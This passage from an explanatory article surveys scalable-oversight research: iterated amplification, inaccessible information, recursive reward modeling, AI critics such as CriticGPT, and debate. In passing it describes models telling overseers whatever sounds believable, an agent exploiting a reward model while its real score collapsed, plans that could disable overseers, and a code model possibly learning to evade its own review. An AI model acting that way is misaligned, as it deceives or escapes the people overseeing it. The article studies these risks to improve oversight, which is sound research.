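Distillation does not lower the cost of training itself, because the team still has to produce the answers the model learns from. Cotra called training cost "a more open question" and did not explore what would have to be true for IDA to be affordable. Hubinger notes that the model can reduce this cost by standing in for H for a fixed share of the work, or whenever it is confident, much as H′ did in 2018.

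Hubinger expected distillation by imitating language, including embedded images and video, to make training efficient enough for tasks that consist mostly of thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. IDA could therefore compete if the main economic uses of advanced AI turn out to be intellectual.

Safety checks could add to the cost. In the version Hubinger analysed, the team regularly inspects the model for deception and other dangerous behaviour. If the training tends to produce models that are hard to inspect, few will pass, and developers will have paid for models they can't use. Training the model directly to pass would help, but it would take more of the team's time and might teach the model to hide its faults.

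The model's performance is limited by what HCH could do, because imitation only moves the model towards HCH. Hubinger expects the finished model to be competitive if people can always break a problem they can't solve into easier ones, but it won't be if some important problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Only the people whose work the model learns from need to be able to break problems down this way, and they can have special training.

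Distillation by reward might do better on both counts, since its training signal could be richer and the model isn't limited to what the team would have written. But answers that only look good are a problem for competitiveness as well as for safety. Hubinger points out that if bad ideas take a long time to fail, the method will look more competitive than it is. The signal may not be richer, either, because a powerful language model could compare answers with the team's in a way that teaches the new model just as much.

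### Where insight comes from

Christiano held a contest for objections to IDA, and a critic used it to raise the problem of insight. A solution may occur to someone after months of thought. People can't observe the mental process that produced it, so they can't split that process into questions for helpers.

Christiano replied that reinforcement learning has no access to this process either. If a model can become creative through trial and error, a team should be able to build up the same ability from simple beginnings. Another participant illustrated this with a case where finding an idea means making a series of choices with two options each. Trying every combination of ten choices takes 1,024 attempts, and of twenty choices over a million. The team first solves problems with ten choices, and the distilled model learns which early choices are promising. On a problem with twenty choices,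 the team can then try every combination of the first ten and have the model assess what remains. If its assessments are good, 1,024 calls to the model replace over a million attempts. In Christiano's view, the difficulty is searching this way without also finding harmful plans that look good.

The critic was not satisfied, because a rival could also train a model to copy a human expert's work without splitting it into small pieces. The rival's model may be better if H splits tasks finely enough to keep the helpers safe, while splitting them less finely may make IDA's model competitive but unsafe. Christiano answered that he was trying to match a particular set of training techniques, and that copying expertise from people raised different problems, which he didn't expect to have clean solutions. This narrower goal was more manageable, but IDA could meet it and still lose to a developer who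 used other techniques.

### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano described a limit that applies even when the competing model is trained only to predict. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. To predict well, it may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they have nothing to check a report of her thoughts against.

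Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, possibly with the help of other accessible information, or if a model that has learned to report checkable facts also reports it correctly. Everything else is inaccessible. A person can check what a bank statement says but may be unable to check who really controls the account. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A model there could learn to predict where the planets will appear after training on a few hundred days of observations, and astronomers could confirm every prediction without learning any mechanics from the model.

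Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. When developers train it to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, they can score its answers only against things they can check. A model that honestly describes its picture of Alice's mind might score well, but so would one that works out which answer the developers will find most believable. This second model tells the truth when they can check the answer, because the truth scores best, and otherwise says whatever sounds right. It may even be the simpler of the two, since it never has to translate its picture of Alice's mind into words.

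Christiano thought honesty might have one advantage. A model that just reports the truth does less computation than one that first works out the truth and then decides what to say. But he didn't know how to make training favour the process that uses less computation without making the models less competitive.

The problem affects competition because inaccessible information can be useful. Christiano compares people who can use only checkable measures to a company that makes every decision with A/B tests. The company would let its code become impossible to maintain and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither loss shows up in the tests. An AI system with an easily measured long-term goal could use everything it knew to pursue it, while people asking which plan would leave them better off might get no reliable answer, because how well off they really are is hard to check.

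In IDA, a model learns what the team can work out. If no series of questions that people can ask and answer leads to a fact, the fact never enters the training data, though a model trained by prediction may still learn it. For this reason Christiano thought it unlikely that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own. He knew of no other approach that made progress on the problem, so he did not consider it a special weakness of IDA, which he still regarded as by far the best concrete strategy to scale up.

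### Translation without a dictionary

Christiano's main example was translation from a language that no available person understands. A model trains on large amounts of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no translated passages. It becomes fluent in both, so it has presumably learned a good deal about what Klingon phrases mean. Developers want it to express that knowledge in English and to explain when a phrase has no exact equivalent or when its translation is uncertain.

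People who don't know Klingon can't rate a model's translations of it. Splitting the task seems more promising. Suppose "qapla" means either "great success" or "minor success", and each passage containing the word favours the correct meaning by odds of 1.01 to 1. A helper who reads one passage can be only 50.2% confident. But if the passages are independent, a thousand of them together favour the correct meaning by about 21,000 to 1.

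What a passage implies about "qapla" depends on the meanings of its other words, which are also uncertain. If "qapla" were the only uncertain word, each helper could report the odds from one passage and H could multiply them. Instead, a helper in charge of half the text would have to report what that half suggests about every word in combination with the others. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has almost 200 million pairs, even without considering idioms or grammar. This information wouldn't fit in an answer short enough for H to use.

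In earlier examples, distillation spared the team from working through the whole tree, because the model had already learned the answers lower in the tree. Here those answers are summaries of enormous amounts of text. Christiano concluded that they would be too large for the model to memorise and would take too much computation to reproduce for every translation. Ordinary training avoids both problems by adjusting the model a little after each passage, until it has a sense of the language that no one had to justify in words, much as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list the sentences from which they learned a word.

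Researchers already had methods for translating without matched texts. Christiano thought these methods were impressive but still lagged behind what models understood. They also worked only for translation and couldn't talk a user through a difficult phrase. He was more interested in the general problem, which would also arise when a model had an intuition that a business plan would make money. Users who ignored such intuitions might fall behind their competitors, while those who followed them could judge the model only by results.

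The tree is limited by the models' ability as well as by the length of its answers. However many people it represents, it is useful only if the models can find good answers throughout. By 2021 Christiano thought the tree could still be arbitrarily large compared with what H could handle alone, but that the models' ability limited its size, as researchers had also found with obfuscated arguments in debate.

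### Imitative generalization

Christiano proposed fixing this with imitative generalization, which he first called learning the prior. Developers would search for a guide to the data that people could use, instead of making the team work through all the data. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it with photographs of dogs.

In her example, developers have labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. They want labels for new photographs, in which some huskies are standing on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn to call a dog a husky when the bottom of the picture is white. This rule fits all the labelled photographs but fails on grass. Imitative generalization would proceed as follows:

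1. The system proposes a guide z, such as a text that describes a husky as a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf.
2. People judge how plausible z is in itself, and how likely each label would be if z were right. Two models learn to predict these judgments, so that people don't have to examine every candidate.
3. The system searches for the guide that maximises

   log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

   where P stands for people's judgments and the sum runs over all labelled photographs x with their labels y.
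4. People use the best guide to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to predict the labels that they would give.

The rule about white pixels and the description of a wolf-like dog fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both and the first term decides between them. If people find the description a thousand times more plausible than the rule, its total is higher by log 1,000. The procedure starts from a person's prior beliefs, instead of the network's built-in tendencies, and updates them on the data. The final model also doesn't have to generalize from snow to grass, because it trains on people's labels for the new photographs.

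For Klingon, the guide would be a helper model that explains phrases. A person reads some Klingon with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word, and training improves the helper until the person guesses well. The person then uses the same helper to judge English translations, and reinforcement learning trains a translator on these judgments. The person's guesses provide the check that was missing before, because they can be compared with the actual next word.

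But good predictions don't guarantee good explanations. The helper could tell the person which word comes next. The person would then guess perfectly without learning any Klingon, and the helper would be no use for judging translations. Only the first term of the formula can rule this out, so people have to be able to recognise such a helper as implausible. People can easily judge how plausible a sentence about huskies is, but nobody knows how to state or calculate this for a helper as complicated as a large neural network. Christiano called his plan for translation more of a "vague hope" than a concrete proposal.

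Barnes described two forms that a larger guide could take. One is a very long text, which might hold enough information, but people would need amplification or debate to navigate it, and some knowledge, perhaps about how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. The other is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A person might notice that a part labelled "husky" responds to a snow detector but not to ears or fur, and reject the label. This second form would require tools for understanding networks that go well beyond labelling a few parts.

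*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Christiano's original account as very high-level, with many details still to work out. Christiano expected even a complete version to have the same upper limit on its abilities as IDA, set by what a tree of people could do, and he accepted that it wouldn't handle every case.

### The end of active work

Christiano has said that he could imagine a way for every version of IDA he came up with to fail. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without many big changes. By early 2018, months before OpenAI published its experiments, he believed it needed more fundamental additions. In 2021 he still called it a plausible algorithm for training superhuman systems, but said that nobody had fully worked it out and that every existing version was unsatisfactory in some way.

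Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) introduced a new non-profit where he would work on theory, at first alone. In *AMA*, an online question session a few days later, he said he mainly wanted to work on conceptual problems. He said he would probably have left sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of the alignment team.

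Christiano had put theory aside to help get applied work started, and had generally expected to go back to it. He explicitly denied that he was returning because the algorithms had turned out not to be ready, which weighs against reading his return as a verdict on IDA.

Unlike most people in the field, Christiano looked for an algorithm with no plausible way to fail. He gave even odds that someone could find one that looked on paper as if it should work, and thought most of his colleagues were much more doubtful. He saw the Klingon example as a reason to change the algorithm even if no one ever needed to translate Klingon. Irving wanted methods that were good enough in practice, so for someone with his aims the example mattered only if similar problems came up in real use before better methods were available.

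Little visible research on IDA followed. Someone asked in an online forum, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, and got no reply. The poster pointed out that Ought had become largely inactive, but also gave a fair reason not to dismiss IDA because of that. Ought had concentrated on parts of a task that a person could finish quickly, and IDA may not need parts that small.

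Christiano remains better known for reinforcement learning from human feedback than for IDA. In that method, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. TIME calls him one of its principal architects. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's controlling non-profit, in September 2026, the Foundation's announcement credited him with foundational work on the method and did not mention IDA.

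Debate and recursive reward modeling began as rivals to IDA and later took over much of the attention it had received. Both date from 2018, and Christiano co-wrote the original debate proposal. He thought recursive reward modeling could get past IDA's ceiling because people can judge a plan by its results without first understanding it, though weaker systems then have to keep a stronger one in check.

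## How did recursive reward modeling and AI critics take over part of its role?

In IDA, a person and several copies of a model work out answers for the next model to learn from. In recursive reward modeling (RRM), people only judge the next model's answers, with help from models they have already trained. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed RRM in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a month after Christiano and colleagues published their experiments on puzzles.

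The proposal assumes that a model can learn what people want from enough examples of their judgments, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Yes-or-no questions are an exception to the second assumption, because checking the answer requires answering the question. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds for these questions too if the model also has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one.

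### Judging a long report

RRM starts with an agent trained against an ordinary reward model. The agent then helps people judge a more difficult kind of work:

```
RRM(H):
    A[1] = agent trained on H's unaided judgments
    for k = 2, 3, 4, ...:
        judge = H with help from A[k-1]
        R = reward model trained to predict the judge's verdicts
        A[k] = agent trained to score well with R
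```

Suppose a city wants a model that writes 200-page reports comparing transit designs. H can't judge such a report in a reasonable time, so H first trains helpers for narrower jobs. One checks facts, another looks for conclusions that don't follow, and a third assesses whether the writing is clear. H can judge the helpers' work without assistance. If the fact checker objects to a ridership figure and points to a table that contradicts it, H only has to look at the table. Once the helpers are good enough, H uses their findings to score whole reports and trains the report writer on those scores.

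If a report contains 400 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, H needs 33 hours to check them all. If the fact checker objects to 20 of them, H can check those in under two hours, but has to trust the fact checker about the other 380.

The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the cost forecast includes maintenance, the writer may learn to leave maintenance out, because that makes its recommended design look cheaper. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose how to divide the assessment and another to point out what the proposal omits.

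The reward model can fail too. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play an Atari game against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed. People can reduce this risk by giving feedback throughout training, so that the reward model learns about the tricks as the agent discovers them. The game's real score exposed the failure, but the transit reports have no such score, so H and the helpers would have to notice a failure themselves.

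### How RRM differs from IDA

Leike and colleagues describe RRM as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively, and one reader asked what was new about RRM. In IDA's terms, RRM uses amplification for judging and then distils by reward. The table compares it with the version of IDA that distils by imitation.

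| | IDA by imitation | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| What H does | Splits a question and combines the replies into an answer | Splits an assessment and combines the findings into a verdict |
| What the earlier model does | Answers subquestions | Summarises, checks or criticises the new model's work |
| What the new model learns | To give the team's answer | To produce work that the team rates highly |
| What limits the new model | What the team can work out | What the team can judge |

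The new model can therefore use abilities that its overseers lack. A model that plans bus timetables might predict that a later last bus would attract passengers, without being able to explain why. IDA by imitation can't use that prediction if H's team can't reproduce it. With RRM, the model can propose the later bus, and H can count the passengers after a month.

Judging plans in hindsight also adds a danger, because people may never get to give a low score to a plan that disables its overseers. Christiano therefore expected developers to have plans judged in advance as well, so that overseers could stop any that were predictably dangerous. The remaining risk would be a plan that looks harmless beforehand but lets the new agent overpower the slightly weaker agents that help judge it.

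Christiano thought it fairly clear that RRM would fail in some possible situations, though perhaps only long after AI had transformed the world. RRM therefore fell short of the standard he set for his own research.

RRM shares IDA's problem of accumulating errors. Leike and colleagues say that whether a narrow agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in the agent it helps train is an important open question. They suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for such mistakes, so that errors shrink from one level to the next. If errors stay within bounds and reward modeling produces aligned agents, IDA's argument by induction also applies to RRM. Meanwhile, the human does a shrinking share of the judging and relies more on the helper agents.

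Leike and colleagues borrow an analogy from the proposal for debate to explain why extra levels might help. Write φ(x) for "H accepts report x". Ordinary reward modeling looks for a report that satisfies

∃x φ(x),

meaning that there is a report H accepts. With a critic, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning that there is a report H still accepts whatever criticism y the critic offers. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", and a few such alternations are enough to express almost any statement that mathematicians care about. This suggests that RRM could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that the critic finds the most damaging criticism and that H responds to it correctly, so those abilities need testing.

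### OpenAI's critics

Leike later moved to OpenAI and co-wrote its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI named RRM, debate and iterated amplification as techniques for supervising work that people can't judge alone, and said its main direction was based on RRM. Its examples included the book summaries and a model that browses the web and supplies quotations to help people check facts.

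OpenAI thought it would probably be very difficult to find an alignment method that kept working however capable models became. It planned instead to align a system good enough to do alignment research, and to have people review the results with AI help. The plan depended heavily on work being easier to judge than to do. Leike conceded that if this wasn't true of alignment research, the field would be in serious trouble anyway, because researchers would struggle to convince anyone to adopt even a good human proposal. OpenAI also warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

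Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a direct test of such assistance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate people at two tasks, summarising one aspect of a text and criticising summaries. Paid reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

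Reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Reviewers could have been accepting bad criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries check the results. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were nearly as sound as the rest. But a person could do the task in about ten minutes, and the largest increase was in minor flaws.

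Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the models could explain every flaw they could detect. A model wrote two summaries, and its own flaw detector chose the better one. In a second version, the model criticised both summaries and a person chose the one with the less serious valid criticism. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, the second method should have worked at least as well as the first. For summaries it worked less well, and the gap stayed about the same in larger models. The same happened with a logic puzzle, but on addition and reading questions the criticisms did better than the detector.

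The gap may partly reflect clues that don't help a judge. The detector might respond to a careless writer's style, for example, without identifying any particular mistake. But if a model can tell that a transit report is poor and can't identify the flaws, H has nothing to check and must either trust the model's rating or ignore it.

### Planting bugs

By 2024, OpenAI was testing critics on the kind of work its models did for customers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited code. The researchers used these rankings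 to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on it.

Planting the bugs helped the contractors recognise a good critique, since they knew where at least one real problem was. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code without planted bugs, the critics performed much worse. Contractors disagreed more often about which critique of this code was better, which probably made the reward model less accurate.

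In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir-private". CriticGPT spotted this error but exaggerated several less important problems.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These bugs are a more realistic test, but they favour people slightly because a person had already caught each one.

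CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues describe its rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as "still quite high". Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest

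score from the reward model + m × number of problems listed,

where a larger m favours longer critiques. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of them and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. The reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly contributed by removing bad comments. They missed some, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that its trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug.

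McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT review answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it should, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. About three-quarters of those reports were wrong, too minor to matter much, or unconvincing to the contractors.

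On difficult competition problems, the critics did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run either program. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault. The researchers suspect that this imbalance explains the result. But it also resembles the situation RRM is meant to handle, where a weaker system judges a stronger one's work.

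The study did not train ChatGPT on the assisted judgments to see whether its code improved. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but noted that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own, which the next model could learn.

### Code review since 2025

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole project and run the code, rather than only read a short program. OpenAI trained it as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further.

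In deployment, the reviewer deliberately misses some bugs to avoid wasting programmers' time. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with probability p of being correct then saves 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 30 minutes on average, so it is worth making only if p is above 37.5%.

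In training, by contrast, catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. OpenAI uses automated checks to grade code while its models learn to write it, and these checks can use information about the task that a reviewer in ordinary use doesn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both training and ordinary use. A model that becomes too good at passing its review might write overly cautious or oddly styled code, and could become harder to review. The experiments on o3 point to a similar risk.

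By October 2025, the deployed reviewer was handling over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

OpenAI takes these similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code, although the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model. But the rates don't account for bugs that both overlook. In a separate test on problems that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Its results on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less time to think. The tests don't show whether Codex's mistakes are harder to spot or whether the writer and the reviewer share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues say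 they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They also worry that teams will treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee.

### People judging with AI help

Tests of people working with AI help have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how well people and an AI checker could judge the accuracy of 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker searched the web and judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people not selected for fact-checking skill were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several people voted.

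The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They gave people only the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, people voting without help were right 71.3% of the time, and the checker was right 60.5% of the time. Using the people's verdicts there and the checker's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

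Help from the checker raised this to 91.3%, but only when people saw its search results and quotations without its verdict. When they also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence, they followed it too readily, including when it was wrong. As people gained practice, even the search results and quotations alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to make their judgments worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adjusting the help. The method also needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong, and people contributed verdicts on only about 15% of the sentences.

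Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found less benefit. They told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments improved accuracy on questions where GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In another study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half also had its guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

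Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If a model is right 75% of the time and a person independently knows 20% of the answers, this strategy is right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of the time. The person doesn't have to judge any of the model's arguments, and the advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

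A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which both papers cite, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI. This is a bad sign for RRM, whose purpose is to help people judge work beyond their own ability. But most of these experiments didn't test people trained to supervise models, and Jain and colleagues show that the right division of labour can produce a gain.

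### Critics of critics

A critic that people can judge without help adds one layer of assistance. In RRM's notation, people train A[1] unassisted and use it to judge A[2]. The method becomes recursive when A[2] helps judge A[3], because people then depend on a helper they could not have trained alone. For the transit report, people might train a second critic to assess the fact checker, then use the improved fact checker to judge the report writer.

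Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues each tested only one layer of critique. Saunders and colleagues suggested "critiquers of critiquers" as a later step. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when a second step would be useful or whether critique could support it. The book summaries came closer to real recursion, but the higher levels added little benefit.

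*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes a more direct test, using critiques of critiques. This helped people judge both human and AI work. One likely reason is that people are often better at comparing two things than at rating one alone, and each new critique gives them something to compare. Another is that higher-level critiques draw attention away from details and towards general principles. The paper suggests training models so that the method works better when AI systems also do the judging. It leaves open how many levels of critique are worthwhile.

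Moving away from the report's details makes it harder to catch a flaw that is itself a detail, such as a wrong ridership figure on page 140. A second critic can expose a false alarm by examining the first critic's complaint, but it has to go back to the report to find a mistake that the first critic missed. People might help train the second critic by adding false complaints to a critique or removing true ones, since they would then know what it should find.

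## How did debate take over part of its role?

A second critic will look for mistakes in a report that the first one missed only if its training rewards it for doing so. Debate provides that reward by making two models opponents. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), five months before Christiano and Amodei published their experiments on IDA. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, a person judges which of them gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Both can be copies of one network, which then improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did.

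In one example, a model called Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and another, Bob, recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a lie. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

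Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, two models that play as well as possible should both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Debate has since attracted much of the research effort that might have gone into IDA. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls debate the predominant protocol in the field.

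### One path through the tree

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many of the primes are below 512 and how many are above. If her two numbers add up to 173, at least one must be wrong, because the correct numbers are 97 and 75. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in half too. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

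This debate moves through a tree of depth ten with two subquestions at each node. It visits one of the tree's 1,024 leaves. A tree of depth twenty has over a million leaves, but a debate about it needs only twenty splits. The judge can rely on a single path because Bob chose it. If Alice's total is false, Bob can always steer towards a false statement that the judge can check, but no path leads to one if the total is true and Alice answers honestly.

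Irving and colleagues use this kind of argument to show which problems debate could settle in principle. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect opponents, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem. Leike and colleagues borrowed this analogy for RRM, and it has the same limits here.

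### How debate compares with IDA

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. The complexity class PSPACE has two equivalent definitions, one in terms of long games between opponents and one in terms of deep recursion. Debate corresponds to the game and amplification to the recursion, so in theory the two methods can handle the same problems.

Debate follows only the disputed branch of the tree, whereas an IDA team counting the primes would ask about both halves of every range. Its answer would depend on all 1,024 leaves, even if a trained model had already learned to answer the lower-level questions.

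In IDA, H or a model that imitates H asks the subquestions, while in debate an opponent trained to find weaknesses chooses which points to challenge, so debate could work even when no person would think of the right question. Debate can also be much shallower. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if it exists, so the judge makes only one comparison. An IDA tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten levels. Irving and colleagues note that IDA could gain the same advantage by training the model that asks subquestions as an opponent of the model that answers them.

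Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, mention the view that debate is a form of IDA in which the argument is the amplification step. They treat the two as separate methods because they consider the person's role in splitting the task central to IDA. But they think both methods assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Developers today usually give a model most of its abilities first and align it afterwards.

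In IDA's terms, debate does its distillation by training models on reward, which also gives them an incentive to please the judge. Irving and colleagues concede that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They reply that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whoever rewards it, and that debate at least adds an opponent rewarded for exposing the trick. Rewarding both models for apparent honesty would remove that protection, because both could then be rewarded for telling the same lie.

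### Games with hidden information

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could choose but not falsify, until the judge had seen four or six. The table shows how often the judge reached the correct digit.

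| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change the claimed digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit, because a lie then had to fit every pixel that the honest player might reveal. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, not trained models, so the result shows what nearly perfect play can achieve but not whether training would produce such play.

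Nobody had a model that could reason better than its judge on such tasks, so the experimenters hid the picture from the judge to give the players more knowledge instead. Later studies did the same with text, and most used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of short arguments did not significantly help people answer these questions.

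Longer debates worked better. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes their design, in which experts read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and a judge who hasn't read it chooses between two answers. The experts can show the judge quotations, which the system certifies as genuine. For comparison, the experimenters use "consultancy", in which one expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as both experts and judges, and the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the expert withheld the relevant evidence, which is harder to do with an opponent present. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not have the same benefit.

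Khan and colleagues got debate to work with language models in 2024. Stronger models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of weaker models or people who hadn't read it. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%, compared with answering without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue for persuasively.

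The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate did better than consultancy on every task. It did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text. Jain and colleagues conclude from this line of work that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

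Debate's strongest results come from the easier case, where the judge cannot see everything and a certified quotation gives it new information even if the argument around it is poor. When the judge can already see everything, the debaters have to improve its reasoning, which is much closer to what an overseer of a superhuman model would need.

Two results from 2026 are a little more encouraging about the harder one. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code, logic and mathematics without giving the debaters a hidden text. Debate did better than consultancy if the judge was above a certain level of ability, as when Claude Opus 4.6 debated before Opus 4.5. The debaters also had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by the same authors, cites an earlier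 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four, success became less likely as the stronger system improved.

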